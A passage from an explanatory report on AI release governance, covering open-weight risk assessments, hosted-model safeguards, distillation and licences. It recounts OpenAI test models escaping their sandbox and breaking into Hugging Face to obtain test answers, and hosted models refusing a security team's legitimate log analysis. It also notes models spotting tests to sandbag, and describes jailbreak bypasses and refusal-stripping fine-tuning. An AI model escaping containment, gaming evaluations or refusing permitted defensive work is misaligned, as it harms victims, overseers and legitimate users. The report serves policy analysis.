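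The verdict on software flaws depended on the assumptions in the last row of the table, and models have since become far better at hacking. An assessor repeating the exercise in 2026 would therefore need new evidence for at least the last three steps, though the six steps themselves still apply. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of the studies had left some of the analysis incomplete. People who disagreed about the dangers of open models had often been addressing different parts of the question.

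The framework can't settle a release decision alone, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of keeping a model closed, and it covers only threats that people have already thought of. The result also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot to what people can find with a search engine but very little to what they can do with a recent open-weight model. Comparing it with the same model behind a hosted service gives a third result, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

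### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third area that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because the model was not close to the High level in that area.

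When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, it assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could improve a finished model but couldn't build a similar one from scratch.

The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures containing mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared program or system to find hidden text.

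They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. If gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well. In biology they also compared it with three leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers anything new.

In biology, fine-tuning made a large difference on long questions about creating biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss refused to answer them, but the fine-tuned version answered and scored higher than human experts, who got only about 20%. It did worse on practical laboratory problems. On a new test that OpenAI built from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that appear nowhere online, no model reached the expert benchmark of 36.4%. Across OpenAI's own four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one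 point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss usually scored higher than other open-weight models, though often not by much. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. This supports OpenAI's claim that the marginal risk was small, but it doesn't show how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

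The training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. When the testers asked the models to attack five simulated networks end to end, none succeeded without hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

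OpenAI also sought outside reviews of its method from SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. On their advice, OpenAI added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and tried better software for running the model in the cybersecurity tests. It declined a recommendation to generate several answers and keep the best in every test, because it expected little gain.

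OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in both areas even after fine-tuning, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that the tools they gave the model were basic. They estimated what a well-funded attacker could have done in mid-2025, and later techniques might get more out of the same weights.

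### Four factors and three zones

OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework that also considers the world into which a developer releases it. It has four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including accidents as well as attackers.
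- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model is too risky to release when its capabilities, the threats and the environment together outpace society's resilience. A model that helps people design dangerous proteins could be too risky to release today but acceptable once DNA suppliers improve their screening. Open weights can also strengthen resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own systems. Whether this reduces overall risk depends on whether defenders move faster than attackers.

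The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted people, or hosts the model while it evaluates a weight release |
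| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a "red line" in an area such as biology or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open-weight and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone. A company could release a hosted model and manage moderate risks with identity checks and filters, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these safeguards. Z.AI took a cautious approach with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, letting vetted security partners test it before publishing the weights. If a developer discovers only after publishing the weights that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on others to limit the damage.

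Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simple checks. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to the model's training, the tools available to it or the release plan.

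The framework is more complete than a capability score but harder to apply consistently. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" of the four factors rather than a separate test for each, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to judge because a developer can't limit downloads to countries with good hospitals and well-defended computer networks, and would have to consider the least prepared countries too.

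### How Kimi K3 compared with closed models

Governments have begun to supply some of the comparisons these methods need. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

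ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

The gap was smaller on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the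 simulation had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker to follow.

These figures don't translate directly into marginal risk, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the versions on sale have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Someone choosing a tool for a crime would therefore be comparing Kimi K3 with closed models that might refuse, so the closed models' advantage would be smaller than the difference in scores.

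Kimi K3 also did better than the previous leading open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on the same network. Kimi K3 looks unremarkable compared with the best closed models, but it would be a clear improvement for someone who wants a model that no provider can monitor or switch off. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 465*, also reported AISI's finding that the gap in hacking skill between the best open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026.

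The evaluation may underestimate what a capable attacker could do with the weights, a weakness that OpenAI's study avoided. The published results are for Kimi K3 as Moonshot supplied it, without fine-tuning for cyberattacks, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a small selection of tests. AISI planned to run its full set of cyber tests once the weights were public, which would give a better estimate but come too late to affect the release.

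### What developers publish, and when

Developers usually describe their tests in a model card or system card, a report published with the model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss report a "model card" because other people would build systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe. A typical report covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it has. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of this information.

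The way a developer releases a model determines how much outsiders can check. Anyone can download gpt-oss, repeat the public tests and try to make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did. But they can't repeat OpenAI's study exactly, because the company kept the fine-tuned versions, used private data and described its training only in outline to avoid giving attackers instructions. With a hosted model, outsiders normally see only the product with its safeguards on. Unless the developer gives them special access, they have to rely on its account of what the model can do without those safeguards.

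Publishing the details, rather than only a one-line assurance that the model is safe, lets readers catch inconsistencies. Wallace and colleagues wrote that no model succeeded on the simulated networks unless it had hints, but according to OpenAI's model card none succeeded even with hints. The two documents also differ on whether the fine-tuned model beat o3 on one of the biology tests. The study's results come from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card's come from the released one, which may explain the differences. Neither difference affects OpenAI's conclusion.

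When a report appears on the same day as a model's open weights, outside scrutiny is less useful because the weights can't be recalled if readers find a serious mistake. Tse and colleagues list peer review among good practices and cite the paper on DeepSeek's R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model became available. Peer review at that pace can improve the next assessment, but outside experts need access before release to influence the decision. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have access to the weights and the model's internal workings, since they can't examine tampering properly through a chat window.

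### What a good result leaves open

Even careful tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. As Zhang recounts, the computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that today's tests can expose a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, Anthropic reported that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts its models, it could keep monitoring how people used this one, an option that a developer with the same doubt would give up by publishing the weights.

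Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, or perform below its ability, which can lead testers to miss a dangerous skill. Training a model to score as highly as possible on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did, should make hidden ability easier to detect, but only for the kinds of task the testers included.

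Comparisons also often lack a good baseline. OpenAI had no human scores for its cybersecurity tests, so it could only say that it expected a professional to solve most of the challenges. Even a good baseline can change during an assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but before it had finished, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss more closely. Their release reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although the model had not become safer.

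If every developer reasons in this way, small increases in risk can add up to a level that nobody would have accepted all at once. Suppose that ten successive releases each score 5% higher than the best open-weight model before them. Each developer can fairly say that it has added little, but the last model scores 63% higher than the one they started from. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that stays in slowly heating water, and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before calculating marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues also say that developers should consider absolute risk, and Tse and colleagues want regular reviews of how far the risk has risen over successive releases. However, once somebody has published a model that exceeds a fixed limit, withholding a similar one may not protect anyone.

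In most cases the company that hopes to release a model also chooses the tests, sets the threshold and interprets the results. OpenAI consulted outsiders about gpt-oss, but it decided which of their recommendations to follow, and its own committee reviewed the evidence. It is useful to involve the developer because it knows the model best and may have training software that no outsider can match. Government testers have no product to sell, but they depend on the access they can get and on the developer's timetable. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before the date Moonshot had already announced for releasing the weights.

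## Hosted access under the provider's terms

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a model can still offer the model to the public by keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the provider decides which ones to answer and how. Brundage and colleagues called this arrangement central access licensing in 2018, when companies were using it for services such as image recognition. Some of the most capable models now reach the public this way.

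### From account to withdrawal

The provider's control begins when a customer opens an account and accepts the terms of use. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and as of February 2026 it did not sell access in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Requests then pass through filters. Many of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse in what the user asks and what the model answers. Rate limits cap how much an account can use the service in a given time. Providers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, because someone can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. A provider can suspend an account if it finds abuse, and can change or withdraw the model for everyone if the model proves too dangerous.

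Brundage and colleagues hoped that speed limits would make some large-scale attacks, such as automated phishing, too expensive. They compared this to old proposals to charge a tiny fee per email to discourage spam. Clear terms of use would also give providers grounds for legal action. But they worried that attackers might reconstruct a model from its answers, and that hosted access would shut out honest researchers along with criminals. They also asked how well a provider could tell whether a use was malicious, which has proved one of the hardest parts of the arrangement.

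### Lending a tool without giving it away

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made the fullest early case for hosting. Structured access means giving people controlled use of an AI system, preventing harmful uses and stopping users from modifying or rebuilding the system to escape the controls. It works because a provider can let people use a model without giving them a file they could copy.

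Shevlane argues that developers can't get the same result by publishing only part of a model, because practical knowledge has no "sweet spot" at which a reader knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had full use of it.

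Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people do with the system, and modification and reproduction controls stop them from removing those limits. Use controls can be part of the software or the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool.

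OpenAI relied heavily on procedure to control how its GPT-3 models were used. It treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (writing social media posts). It also preferred narrow applications, so it was likely to approve a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions but unlikely to approve an open-ended one. Ten months after Shevlane's paper appeared, OpenAI released an open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. When users can ask for anything, a provider can't rely on approving applications in advance and has to judge individual requests, often without knowing who is asking or why.

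### How Claude Fable 5 handles risky requests

Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Two months earlier, it had limited a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic said that new safeguards made a general release possible. It also offered Fable 5's underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners.

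When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Sending the request to Opus is less disruptive than refusing it, so Anthropic could make the classifiers broad. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. The rate differed greatly between users, because at launch Fable 5 passed on most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

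Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the filters block so many cybersecurity requests. They are meant to stop clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which could come from an attacker or the program's owner. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who tricks the classifier slightly will usually get an answer to one of these instead of something dangerous. A wider margin gives more protection but frustrates more honest users, and Fable 5's was much wider than any earlier Anthropic model's.

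Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

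Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic then tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By that measure, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

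The case also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

A provider can also loosen its filters after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in the company's tests. Anthropic presents this as a drop in false alarms, which would mean that the original filters had mostly been catching harmless questions. The people asking those questions got a weaker model for two months so that Anthropic could release Fable 5 sooner.

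### Rules for granting and revoking access

Anthropic decided which customers would get which version of its model in consultation with the US government. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that developers' decisions about access are improvised, opaque and poorly supported by evidence. OpenAI's safety policy at the time, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define who would count as trusted.

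They propose that developers adopt Responsible Access Policies, which would have three main parts:

- **Test each style of access.** A model may be safe to chat with but dangerous if customers can fine-tune it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the provider's own fine-tuning service.
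- **Assess each group of users.** Members of the public, research organisations and governments differ in their aims, skill, time and resources.
- **Commit to rules in advance.** The developer would say which findings would lead it to extend or withdraw a style of access for a group, and who would make the decision.

The developer would combine the first two parts in a table, with an assessment for each pairing of access style and user group. If the evidence was unclear, the developer could first watch how a group used the model through a closely monitored service. It would be most cautious about access it could not take back, such as letting users download the weights.

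Advance commitments help outsiders check whether a company has kept its word, and they let businesses and researchers plan. They also limit the temptation to widen access just to gain customers. But Kembery and Reed acknowledge that it is hard to predict what different attackers could do, and that vague definitions would create loopholes. A published policy that a company applies badly could even do harm by making legislation seem unnecessary.

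### Misuse that gets past the filters

Providers' own reports show that determined attackers get useful help from hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware sellers and propagandists. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data.

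The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of copying. This fits the company's claim that Fable 5's stricter filters work, but the public could use Fable 5 for only a little over two of the nine months. Also, a provider can report only the misuse it detects.

Checking who opens an account doesn't help if someone steals access from an honest customer. One criminal used a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Suspending an account can also come too late for the first victim. In one breach of a software company, the attackers were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. Still, Anthropic could cut the attackers off and share what it had learned with authorities and other companies.

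### Copying a model through its answers

The 2018 worry about reconstructing a model from its answers has become a practical problem. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can distill a hosted model without permission by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the replies.

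Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Rate limits do little against copying on this scale, because the exchanges averaged roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work. The companies bought access from resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Individual requests often looked harmless, so Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts.

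Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a congressional investigation found Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries even after American companies tightened their controls. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications found that institutions linked to China's military were among those using American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

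These findings are better evidence of how much copying took place than of how much it helped. Anthropic's figures count exchanges and don't measure how much of any rival model's ability came from Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the three developers and supports American limits on chip exports to China. But even partial copying weakens the case for hosting, because the new model may lack the original's safeguards and its developer may publish the weights.

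Brundage and colleagues expected clear terms of use to make legal action easier. The responses Anthropic lists are mostly technical: better detection, stricter checks on the kinds of account that copiers exploited most, and changes to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. Anthropic also shares information with other companies and the authorities, but doesn't mention suing anyone.

### The Hugging Face breach

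Filters can also fail by blocking the people they are supposed to protect. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models.

On 9 July an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, began attacking Hugging Face. It got in through a malicious dataset that made the company's data-processing software run the attacker's code. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real alarms from noise, detected the intrusion. The attack ended on 13 July.

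The security team then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This let them finish in hours what would usually have taken days, and they didn't have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials it mentioned, to another company.

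Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Emily Forlini collected the reactions in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (*Fortune*, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do.

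On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models had carried out the attack. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with fewer refusals than usual and without the filters it applies to customers. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with programs. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI connected its tests to the break-in only on 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face about some exposed credentials and learning that the company had already cancelled them.

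A second Hugging Face report identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they had "refused a large part of that work." Fable 5's usual fallback to Opus would have been little help, since Opus refused too.

The refusals are to be expected from filters that block ambiguous requests, because an investigator's log contains the same commands that an attacker would type. The case is good evidence that filters can block a legitimate defender in an emergency. It also supports Hugging Face's advice to other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

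The case is much weaker evidence for removing those measures, as Sacks seemed to want. Whether to remove them depends partly on how often filters stop attackers, which the case does not show because OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test. The attack also does not show that open-weight models help criminals, since closed models carried it out. Hosted models might also have worked for the defence if a provider had vetted the security team in advance and relaxed the filters for it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the breach. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which many smaller victims would lack.

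### Power, privacy and loss of service

A provider can use the same controls to block criminals or anyone else. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that hosting can centralise access, expose customers' requests to the provider and exclude people through price or eligibility rules.

This power can be hard for users to see. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, at the launch of Fable 5, that it would make the model less effective on some requests related to developing advanced AI. Unlike the other safeguards, these limits would be invisible to users and would not involve switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But customers can't challenge a limit they can't see, and a company that restricts work on advanced AI may be holding back its competitors.

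Shevlane answers the objection about power by arguing that publishing a model gives everyone the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. Wide availability may also favour those who already have power, because an employer can use AI to watch staff, who can't easily use it to watch their employer. Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies help set the rules for access. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but it does little to protect customers whose provider still writes most of its own rules.

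Privacy conflicts more directly with safety, because a provider needs records to find an attack spread over many requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping business customers' requests to these two models, and the answers, for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. The rule also applied to customers who used the two models through another company's cloud service. The terms for Anthropic's other models did not change. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Anthropic says consumers saw no change because it already kept their data.

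Providers are now looking for ways to detect misuse while storing less user data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic has since made some organisations eligible to use Fable without data retention. If such systems could detect as much misuse as providers find by reviewing stored records, hospitals and law firms would have less reason to avoid hosted models.

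Customers can also lose access to a hosted model suddenly. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic suspended it for all users in response to a US government order. Businesses that had started to depend on it had to use something else until Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Even a well-designed Responsible Access Policy could not have prevented the suspension, because a developer's commitments don't bind a government.

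### What outside researchers can examine

An ordinary account is a poor tool for auditing a model. The researcher can't inspect the model's inner workings, and the provider's filters block many of the requests needed to test for dangerous abilities. The provider may also change the model during a study. Hidden limits are worse than open refusals, because they may lead a tester to record the model as less capable than it is.

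Shevlane suggests ways to give researchers more access to a model without releasing its weights. A researcher could send the provider a program that analyses the model's internal activity, and the provider could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. It is unclear how much detail a provider can reveal before someone could use it to rebuild the model.

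Kembery and Reed describe a similar mix, in which a government safety institute might get the weights, trusted researchers might fine-tune the model through an API, and the public would get a chat window. They warn that giving safety researchers too little access could delay work that would make later models safer.

At present such access usually depends on the developer's consent. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the two would publish their findings independently, and they also agreed to disclose the terms of their engagement. This is more openness than most customers or researchers can expect, but OpenAI offered it only after its models had broken into another company. Shevlane proposes that governments require developers to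 give outside researchers a minimum level of access, so that audits would not depend on a developer's invitation.

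## Licences and gated downloads for model weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer filter that person's requests or close their account. It can still set legal terms in a licence and ask who people are before sharing the files. These terms now apply to a large share of AI use. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, open-weight models' share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026).

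### How a licence binds people

A licence gives permission on certain conditions. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, lets anyone copy, change, fine-tune and sell the model without paying a fee, as long as they keep the copyright notice on every copy and obey the law. Large businesses must also meet some extra conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions is no longer covered by the licence, and the developer can try to take them to court.

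A developer could go to court to enforce a licence under copyright or contract law. Copyright would bind everyone, including people who got the weights from someone else, but it is doubtful that the law treats weights as a protected work. A contract can hold without copyright, but it binds only people who agreed to it, for instance by clicking "accept" before the download.

Someone who receives a modified copy from a third party may never have agreed to the original developer's terms. Many developers therefore require users to pass the terms on. One MiniMax licence requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product that uses it, to include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with MiniMax AI". If they use the model to improve another model and release the result, the improved model's name must begin with "MiniMax". Another licence, listed in the online catalogue ScanCode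 LicenseDB, requires users to agree not to use the models or any derivatives for certain banned purposes, or let others do so.

Other licences let people who modify a model put stricter terms on their version. MiniMax built its Music 3 model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need MiniMax's written permission to use Music 3 commercially, according to *MiniMax commercial licensing*, a guide by Comfy, which sells such permissions.

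### Permissive, use-restricted and company licences

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow any use, including commercial use. Their main condition is that users keep the notices that credit the original developer.

Responsible AI Licences, known as RAIL, also let people copy and modify a model, but they ban certain uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) sorted their restrictions into 22 clauses. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. RAIL spread quickly after the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted it, and by January 2024 it covered 24% of the models on Hugging Face that had a licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) later put RAIL at 12.1% of models and open-source licences at 61.5%. The two studies may have counted differently,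 so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Companies also write licences for their own models, often combining commercial conditions with a list of banned uses. Meta's licence for Llama 4 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, according to IntuitionLabs. Llama's terms also included an acceptable use policy and conditions for redistributing the model. Meta dropped all of these when it released a new open-weight model under Apache 2.0 in 2026, as the research firm Futurum Group notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

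### What the leading models of late 2026 carry

Brand and Lambert (2026) observe in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have both moved to Apache 2.0, while the Chinese developers of the most capable open-weight models have become more restrictive.

| Model | Licence | Main condition beyond keeping notices |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
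| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Z.AI's own | Companies that sell access to models must pass a Z.AI security review if their group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in 12 months |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.AI) | MIT | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Alibaba's own | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | MiniMax's own | Companies need an agreement above $20 million in revenue, and the licence bans some uses |
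| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | MIT | None |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | None |

The terms for Qwen and the MiniMax threshold come from *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free"), published in 2026 by the Chinese business site Huxiu. *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* (The Next Web) reports DeepSeek's choice, and *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports Meta's.

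Most of the new conditions protect revenue. Running open models for other people has become a large business, and the developers want a share of it, according to Huxiu. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 licence only required very large products to display the model's name, as Willison notes. The K3 licence keeps that requirement and adds the $20 million rule. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Some sellers fall below it, including SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of this kind, which had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu.

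GLM-5.3 is different because its licence's main condition concerns security. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.AI had advertised the previous version, GLM-5.2, as an MIT release with "no regional limits". Z.AI says in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's hacking skills developed faster than the company expected. The new licence keeps nearly all of the MIT text but adds a security review, and Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a company may not know whether it has reached the $10 billion threshold.

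The review could help if it led a very large cloud company to watch its customers more closely. But the licence doesn't require a review for a hosting company with $9 billion in revenue or for a criminal who rents a few processors. The technology firm noze concludes in *GLM-5.3* that the licence works like the MIT licence for almost everyone.

Developers can also change a model's licence after publication. *Update LICENSE*, a public record from MiniMax, shows that the company changed the licence label on one of its M2 models from "mit" to "modified-mit". People who downloaded the model before the change could argue that the original licence still covers their copies.

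### Gated downloads

A gated download adds a check before people receive the files. On Hugging Face, a developer can make visitors log in, accept terms and share their username and email address. The developer can also ask for details such as the applicant's employer, country and intended use, and can approve everyone automatically or decide case by case.

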